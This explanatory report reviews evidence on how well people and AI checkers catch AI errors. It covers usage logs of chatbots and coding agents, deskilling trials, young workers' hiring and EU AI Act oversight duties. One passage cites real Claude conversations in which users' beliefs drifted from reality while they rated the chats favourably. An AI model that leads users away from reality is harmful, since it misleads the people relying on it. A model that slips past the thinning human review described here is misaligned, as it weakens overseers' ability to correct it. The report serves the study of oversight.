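If AI help makes people repeat a model's errors, using a second AI as the checker instead may not solve the problem, because the two models may make the same errors. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 when two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and an unaided human committee.

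Someone who always knew which source was right would therefore score 78–79% choosing between a model and a human committee, but 74.9% choosing between the two models. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

Some of the differences matter for safety. On household-robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. Replacing the people with a second model would mean losing some of their corrections, though it would also remove some needless refusals.

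These figures probably overstate how much people add in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models made mistakes, and they excluded several because models already scored near the maximum. The human answers also came from three people, while many workplaces assign one reviewer.

A stronger model leaves less for people to correct. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o and then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. But it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. For checking simple facts, accountability or guarding against unusual failures may soon be a stronger reason to keep people involved than average accuracy.

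Debate does not reliably make AI judges more accurate either. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

Adding more copies of the same judge did not help. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to start from a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. An organisation that relies on AI checkers therefore has a reason to use models from several developers, even if one model is more accurate than the rest.

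## Usage logs, incident records and surveys

Records of real use can rarely give an error-catch rate because in ordinary work, unlike in experiments, nobody knows which AI outputs are wrong. They do show how people behave when they aren't being tested, and they cover far more people than any experiment. Many of the largest logs belong to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic can see how customers use its products, but it has an interest in showing that customers use them well.

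### Questioning a chatbot's answers

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. It used a list of 24 behaviours that the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed to describe safe and effective use of AI, only 11 of which can show up in a chat. A Claude model read every conversation and recorded whether each of the 11 was present.

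About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviours were in those conversations than in the rest.

| Behaviour | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the result over several messages | +9.7 |
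| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but they questioned it less. The declines are small, but the rest of the data would suggest increases. People refined their results more often when there was a finished product, and users who refined were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Longer conversations probably explain part of that link, because they give people more chances to do both.

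Anthropic suggests that polished output may look as if it needs no checking, or that accuracy matters less for things like the layout of an app. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Chat logs in general miss such checks. The index mostly captures checks that involve talking to the AI, and these may not be the best kind. Some programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues asked the agent to check its own code and still missed the defect.

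### Failures that users let pass

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked at what happens when a chatbot fails. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access, and drew 1,000 English conversations from each of the 27 months up to July 2025. Their main analysis covers the 20,969 conversations that remained after they removed two large groups of near-identical ones, one based on a viral recipe for writing image prompts and the other apparently produced by an automated agent in a gaming chat.

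AI models did all the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency (skill with AI) from minimal to high. It looked for 17 skilled behaviours, such as refining a request, and seven unskilled ones, such as accepting answers passively. Separately, three models listed signs of good or bad quality in each conversation. One of them then used these lists to decide whether the AI had failed and whether the failure was visible, meaning the user openly reacted to it. Failures with both visible and invisible elements counted as mixed.

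The next table converts the published percentages into rounded numbers per 100 conversations.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Visible failure | 3 | 38 |
| Mixed | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure | 21 | 14 |

Potts and Sudhof emphasise that 86% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22% of the most fluent users' failures. The gap is much smaller per conversation, with invisible failures in 21 of every 100 conversations for the least fluent users and 14 for the most fluent. If the mixed cases are included, the most fluent users had slightly more conversations in which something went wrong without an open reaction (26 in 100, compared with 21). They also attempted much harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5. In a statistical model that adjusted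 for complexity and conversation length, greater fluency was associated with more success and more visible failures.

Part of this result is true by definition, because pushing back raises a user's fluency rating and also makes failures visible. An independent measure of skill, such as a test taken beforehand, would avoid this overlap.

It is also often unclear why a user stopped replying. Potts and Sudhof count the "walkaway", in which the user leaves before getting what they wanted, as a type of invisible failure. They found that it was characteristic of the least fluent users, but someone who closes the window may have realised that the answer was useless. A mistake that both the user and the labelling models missed would count as a success. User ratings would not solve these problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real Claude conversations in which users' beliefs or actions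 drifted from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

### Knowing the subject

Potts and Sudhof measured skill with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines knowledge of the subject, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who had never programmed in Python but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce would count as an expert.

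A session was a "verified success" if the user achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user had a software job.

| | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
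| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Occupation mattered less than expertise. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

If catching errors follows the same pattern, a working knowledge of a subject is enough to be a useful checker, and many people could do it. But "trouble" here means an error message, a failed test or another visible failure. A session could count as a verified success and still contain a silent defect, because the tests used to verify it may have missed the defect. Deep expertise might matter more for catching those errors, and these data would not show it.

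The expertise rating also has some of the same circularity as the fluency study, because one of the signals Claude used was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

Experts also had more to check. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for each message from a novice.

### How experienced users supervise agents

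Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take all actions without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

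Anthropic infers that users stop approving every step and start watching for when they are needed. That could be an improvement, because repeated approval easily becomes a reflex. But the interruption rate is fairly weak evidence that users are watching. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic classified, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, users step in to inform or correct the agent in about 1.6% of turns at first and about 3% later.

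This does not necessarily mean that experienced users catch twice as many errors. A beginner who reads a proposed action and refuses it can also catch an error, without interrupting work in progress. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Some of the apparent change in habits could come from less committed users dropping out.

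By contrast, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025. Their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. There may have been less to correct, or people may have become complacent, and intervention counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, but it could see only single actions, not whole sessions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Supervision therefore seems thinnest on the most complex tasks, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. However, only 0.8% of actions across all tasks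 appeared to be irreversible, so people could still undo many of the mistakes they noticed late.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure. When it is confident but wrong, it doesn't ask, so somebody else has to find the mistake.

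Anthropic warns that these habits may not carry over to other fields, because programmers can test and compare code before releasing it. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract unsupervised has no comparable way to test it.

### What programmers keep

Chat logs end before anyone uses the result, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) links almost 18,000 coding sessions to the code that programmers finally saved in their projects. The programmers worked on public, open-source software and had chosen to install a tool that recorded their sessions, so they are probably more enthusiastic about coding agents than most programmers.

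These users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They threw away about 30% of the code the agents wrote. Some of that code was surely sound but no longer wanted, so the figure does not measure errors caught.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, a practice known as vibe coding. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% within eight months. About 65% of the agent's output survived in them, compared with 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better suited to these tasks, or that users may have examined it less.

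They also ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each change. Vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code written jointly. Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where the saved code had more flaws, so weaker scrutiny is the likelier explanation. The comparison isn't conclusive, because people may choose vibe coding for projects where security matters little, and a scanner can raise false alarms.

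This is about as close as logs come to measuring missed errors, because an independent tool examined what users had let through. To calculate the share of errors users caught, Baumann and colleagues would also need to know how many flaws users had removed before saving. They could find out by running the scanner on the agent's first drafts, though it would still detect only the kinds of flaw it was built to recognise.

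### More output than people can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) describes a company where agents produce much more than the staff can follow. By August, agents that worked interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. An employee who spent all their time supervising would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

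Even non-technical employees would need an estimated half of the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have turned instead to what the report calls "meta-work", which includes building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the systems that the agents run in. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

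Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects these findings to research on earlier automation, which concluded that new machines give people different work instead of simply less of it. He notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This objection is useful because if an idle agent costs the company little, so does waiting for a careful review. But managers who treat waiting as waste will pressure people to approve work faster.

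Good supervision doesn't require reading every word, since much of an agent's output consists of intermediate steps. But there are signs of thinner review outside Anthropic too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments were far rarer still on code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents. A reviewer can read carefully without commenting, and routine code needs less discussion, so checking may have declined less than comments have.

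Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which developers must explain AI-assisted work to an auditor. They also collected statements from people at the leading AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Few people are better qualified to read such code than these researchers, so if even they have stopped, lack of knowledge cannot be the main reason, at least not yet. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, the researchers' ability may still be high while their effort has fallen towards zero.

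### Errors that came to light

Incident records start from an error that somebody found, so they can show who found it. Outsiders found the errors in all three cases described at the start. But a list of incidents exaggerates the role of outsiders because it leaves out most of the errors that insiders catch.

Such lists alone also can't show which group checks its work less well, because they leave out how many AI-assisted filings each group submitted. Suppose a list has 100 court filings with invented citations, 60 from people representing themselves and 40 from lawyers. If the first group submitted 1,000 AI-assisted filings and the lawyers submitted 10,000, then 6% of the first group's filings and 0.4% of the lawyers' ended up on the list. If the totals were reversed, the figures would be 0.6% and 4%. A filing also gets onto the list only if somebody looks up the citations, and a party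 facing a well-funded law firm is more likely to be found out.

Past incidents are more useful for testing a new kind of check. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website and concluded that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so the AI reviewer would have added to what they caught. The result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs. It also doesn't show whether the AI would have caught the bugs that human reviewers did catch.

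Some failures never become incidents because no single case looks wrong. Epic, which makes hospital records software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers tested the model, which was already in use, its "area under the curve" was only 0.63. This means that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

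A doctor would have trouble noticing this on the ward. Suppose a doctor remembers five such pairs of patients, and the pairs are independent. A model with a score of 0.63 has about a 39% chance of ranking at least four of the five correctly, which would make it look good. In practice doctors have even less evidence. A high score for a patient who stays well may be a false alarm, or prompt treatment may have prevented the illness. When the model gives a low score to a patient the doctor has already diagnosed, the doctor has little reason to look at the score.

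Sánchez notes that doctors can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use did not reveal the model's decline across patients as a group. Finding it took records from many patients and someone with the time and training to analyse them. Catching failures like this one depends less on the skill of individual doctors than on whether a hospital collects the right data and assigns someone to study it.

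### What workers report

Surveys can reveal checks that leave no trace in a log, such as phoning a colleague. A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues covered 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Potts and Sudhof cite the survey as evidence that expert users can also become uncritical.

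The first result fits the experiments in which people who distrusted AI caught more errors. The second is harder to interpret, because confident people may check more or may just be more inclined to describe themselves as critical thinkers. The programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident too, so choosing reviewers for their self-confidence would be risky.

Surveys about time and productivity are more common than surveys about checking. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers on how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are this large. An early look at what some respondents had published suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates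 of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier evidence that people overrate the help they get from AI.

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers believe AI saves them 11 hours a week. It calls the hidden work of minding AI systems "botsitting". The report comes from the research institute of Glean, a company that sells AI to workplaces, with co-authors from several universities. The 11 hours may not subtract the time spent botsitting. For example, a worker who saves 11 hours of drafting but spends four hours checking gains seven hours, and could truthfully answer 11 or seven when asked how much time AI saves.

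In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it, so by their own account much of their AI-assisted work still needed their attention. A year later, according to Bodkin and colleagues, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. These figures measure different things, so they do not show how fast delegation has grown. They also do not show how carefully people check Claude's work, because "supervises" could mean anything from a close reading to a glance.

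People may misremember what they checked, so employers and researchers could compare survey answers with logs of the same work. For example, an employee might report having read every AI-drafted contract before sending it, when the logs show that some of the longest contracts were open for less than a minute.

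## Whether people who use AI keep and acquire the skill to check it

The researchers at AI companies who now barely look at raw code learned to read it before AI could write it for them. The supply of such people could shrink in several ways. Experts may lose the skill as they rely on AI. Novices who rely on AI may never acquire it, and The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats this as a separate and more awkward problem. Fewer novices may also enter the occupation, because employers hire fewer of them or students choose other subjects. Regular practice without AI could help experts whose skills have faded, but it would not help graduates who were never hired.

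### Whether experts get worse

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera inspections of the bowel. The doctors' clinics had begun routinely using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors need this unaided skill to catch growths that the AI fails to mark, so a real decline would mean more omission errors.

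Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall. If about half of the procedures came from each period, a rough margin of error for the fall runs from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Margondai and colleagues list the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. Sánchez concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

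*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested doctors again after taking the AI away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
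| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than before they got it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain between those two periods almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure, because those who did most of the procedures in the last phase had found more growths from the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

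Budzyń and colleagues found a fall equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the earlier study's is therefore unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

In the Norwegian data, doctors found a growth in 56% of patients under surveillance because of earlier growths or cancer, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms, so the mix of patients can also matter a lot. At those rates, a six-point fall would require about 22 in every 100 patients to move from the surveillance group to the symptoms group. A shift that large would be hard to overlook, but smaller differences in age, sex and reason for the examination could together account for part of the fall.

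Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors' unaided performance while they were still using AI in other procedures, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested it once the AI was no longer available. Doctors who are used to the AI marking growths may at first search less thoroughly without it, then recover the habit. If so, they have lost vigilance more than skill. This is only partly reassuring, because overseers have to catch errors while they are using AI.

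The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI. When the researchers tested the inexperienced doctors without AI again, the doctors were on average about 17 months further into the study, and they might have improved more if they had worked without AI throughout. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after AI was introduced, while weaker ones showed no significant change. That pattern would widen the gap between strong and weak checkers without anyone losing skill, but it is hard to attribute to AI because the doctors were also gaining experience.

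*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested checking more directly and found a similar difference between vigilance and skill. Over four weeks, people judged the accuracy of possible misinformation, partly with help from an AI. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. But by the fourth week, their accuracy when they judged new items alone immediately after using the AI had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they missed more fake content. Their unaided accuracy before each use of the AI did not change significantly. So they seem to have become less vigilant after using the AI, and four weeks of AI-assisted checking did not make them better checkers.

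Evidence from aviation gives stronger reason for concern about experts. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow what was happening, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had worried about manual skills as well. Diagnosing failures is more important than manual skill for someone overseeing an AI system.

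### Whether novices learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the concepts, could read the code and could find errors in it. The quiz left out code writing because developers can easily look up syntax.

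Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. AI did not make developers significantly faster, so on average those who used it learned less and saved little or no time.

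How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
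| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, and someone who already understood the subject fairly well would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question. The groups are also very small. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would need to randomly assign people to ways of using AI.

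The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show whether those who worked without AI would still have been ahead a month later. The assistant was an older model, GPT-4o, and worked only through chat. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because users would spend less time working out what to ask.

Larger trials have tested people after removing the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant for the first part. Everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. Among the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification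 solved 76%. All the groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand, so differences in initial skill are a less likely explanation than in the Trio experiment.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of an immediate drop in effort than of a lasting loss of skill. People do not forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Those who had used AI had probably missed some practice or become less willing to try once the assistant was removed without warning. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. They skipped significantly more problems in the first experiment, but the gap in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

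Employers may also overestimate what their staff have learned if they see only work done with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI. People who asked for help did worse afterwards, and their scores with AI overstated how well they could do alone.

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly allowed some of 210 college students to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Students with access scored about six percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, and their advantage was just as large a week later. They mostly used AI to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% used it to draft text. The gains were largest among students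 in the middle of the class, so this kind of help may not bring the weakest students closer to the rest.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with AI can improve people's own writing even when the AI does much of the work. They taught 2,238 people five principles of good writing and had some of them practise on a cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles. Those who used the tool made less effort than those who practised alone, but wrote better letters without AI immediately afterwards and a day later. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter improved by the AI learned as much as those who practised with the tool.

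The results may conflict because AI helps people learn when it shows or explains something they can study, and hinders them when it takes over the problem-solving they need to practise. A cover letter that follows five stated principles is a good example to copy, but a developer who is given finished code may not see the errors they would have learned from. None of these trials ended by giving people wrong AI output and counting the errors they caught. The closest test was the Trio experiment's questions about finding errors, where AI use lowered scores.

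### Whether fewer people enter the occupation

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

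The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Both patterns would be expected if AI were replacing the work that beginners used to do, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

There is good reason to be cautious about the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It is about 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves it to nine, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. The adjustment doesn't show whether the job market has worsened for graduates in general or AI is affecting the kinds of work that graduates do. The gap is also larger in this payroll sample than in national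 surveys.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that these jobs began to deteriorate too early for AI to be the main cause. In US unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after the release. The rise closely tracked interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for those, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

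Unemployment records miss graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT. But the LinkedIn job records end in December 2024, and the payroll shortfall grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the payroll shortfall. The most plausible explanation is that something other than AI started the decline and AI has since contributed, though nobody has established how much.

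Danish records show little effect of AI use on earnings or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. It ruled out effects larger than 2% on either measure two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also held for early-career jobs. The records end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI agents have changed hiring since, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

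Students may also react to news about AI and scarce jobs by choosing other subjects, so fears about AI could reduce the supply of programmers even if AI has destroyed few jobs. Those fears may be exaggerated. Frank and colleagues found that, among people who graduated by 2024, those whose courses had covered more of the work AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and higher starting pay if they entered an occupation highly exposed to AI.

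The cause of weak hiring matters to the supply of overseers mainly because it affects how long the weakness will last. A graduate who can't find a programming job because interest rates are high misses the same experience as one whose tasks an AI has taken over. But employers would probably start hiring again after an ordinary downturn, whereas they might never again hire people for tasks that AI does more cheaply.

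### Whether a shortage of overseers would follow

A fall in hiring reduces the number of experienced people only slowly. Take a hypothetical occupation of 1,000 people who can all check AI output, in which 25 people start and 25 retire every year. If the number starting falls by 19%, about 950 people will remain after ten years, and the whole shortfall will be among those with ten years' experience or less. If, in addition, only half of the new entrants learn to check well, about 850 capable checkers will remain. In this example, the failure to learn removes more capable checkers than the fall in hiring does. It would also be harder to notice, because the total number of people in the occupation would still be close to normal.

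Whether 850 checkers are too few depends on how much checking is needed. Better AI checkers could reduce that need, and growing use of AI could increase it. The "Missing Junior Loop" in the model by Catalini and colleagues also depends on the assumption that people build expertise only through routine work or practice that imitates it. If people can learn to check without spending years doing the work, fewer entry-level jobs would not necessarily lead to a shortage of checkers.

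Some evidence suggests that doing the work helps people learn to check it. In the experiment on silent defects, better programmers caught more errors, while experience with AI agents did not predict success. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong AI estimates had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. These findings link checking to skill and experience, but they don't show that hands-on work is the only way to acquire them, and people who can already do a job differ in many ways from those who can't.

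Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI erodes the abilities overseers need, and that novices who rely on it may never develop them. The Trio experiment supports the worry about novices. The claim about experts rests on weaker evidence, especially now that the Norwegian trial has found no lasting loss. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include rotating people's duties and preserving skills in the field. These seem sensible precautions if the burden is small, but employers may find it hard to enforce practice without AI. In two pilot studies for the Trio experiment, between a quarter and about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

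Some evidence also supports the reply that people can learn to check work separately from learning to do it. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment fixed more defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Training reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment. The cover-letter experiments suggest that people can learn a standard by studying good examples instead of producing their own. Checking could also become a way into an occupation, since Danish employers have created new tasks that include AI oversight.

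This kind of teaching should work best where someone can write the standard down. Trainees can learn a list of common billing errors or practise looking up citations. It is less clear how a course would teach them to notice that a book's title doesn't fit its supposed author, as Rudge did with the Deloitte report. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from practice and mentoring. If so, the experience beginners are now less likely to get may be what they would most need as overseers.

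Feedback is probably essential for learning to check AI work, but a junior employee who approves AI drafts all day may never hear about the errors that got through. Employers could plant errors in the drafts and reveal them right after each review, which would turn some of the checking into training.

None of these studies compared the two routes directly. An employer could do so by randomly assigning new staff to do the work by hand, to review AI output with planted errors and feedback, or to review it without feedback. A year later, everyone would check the same unfamiliar AI output. If the reviewers who got feedback caught as many errors as the people who did the work by hand, such training could teach much of what entry-level jobs used to teach. If they caught far fewer, employers that want capable overseers later would have to keep paying beginners to do some work that AI could do more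 cheaply.

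## Laws and working arrangements for human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, will soon require employers in the EU to appoint capable overseers for "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not enough people have the skill. These systems include those that help employers choose job applicants or lenders decide who gets credit, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

### What the EU AI Act requires

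The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a system that enables its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- override its output, or decide not to use it at all
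- stop it safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires deployers to measure that share. An employer might therefore formally comply by appointing a qualified person who misses most errors. Regulators could object that Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, but the article doesn't define the word.

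The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. Explaining the two kinds of error to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

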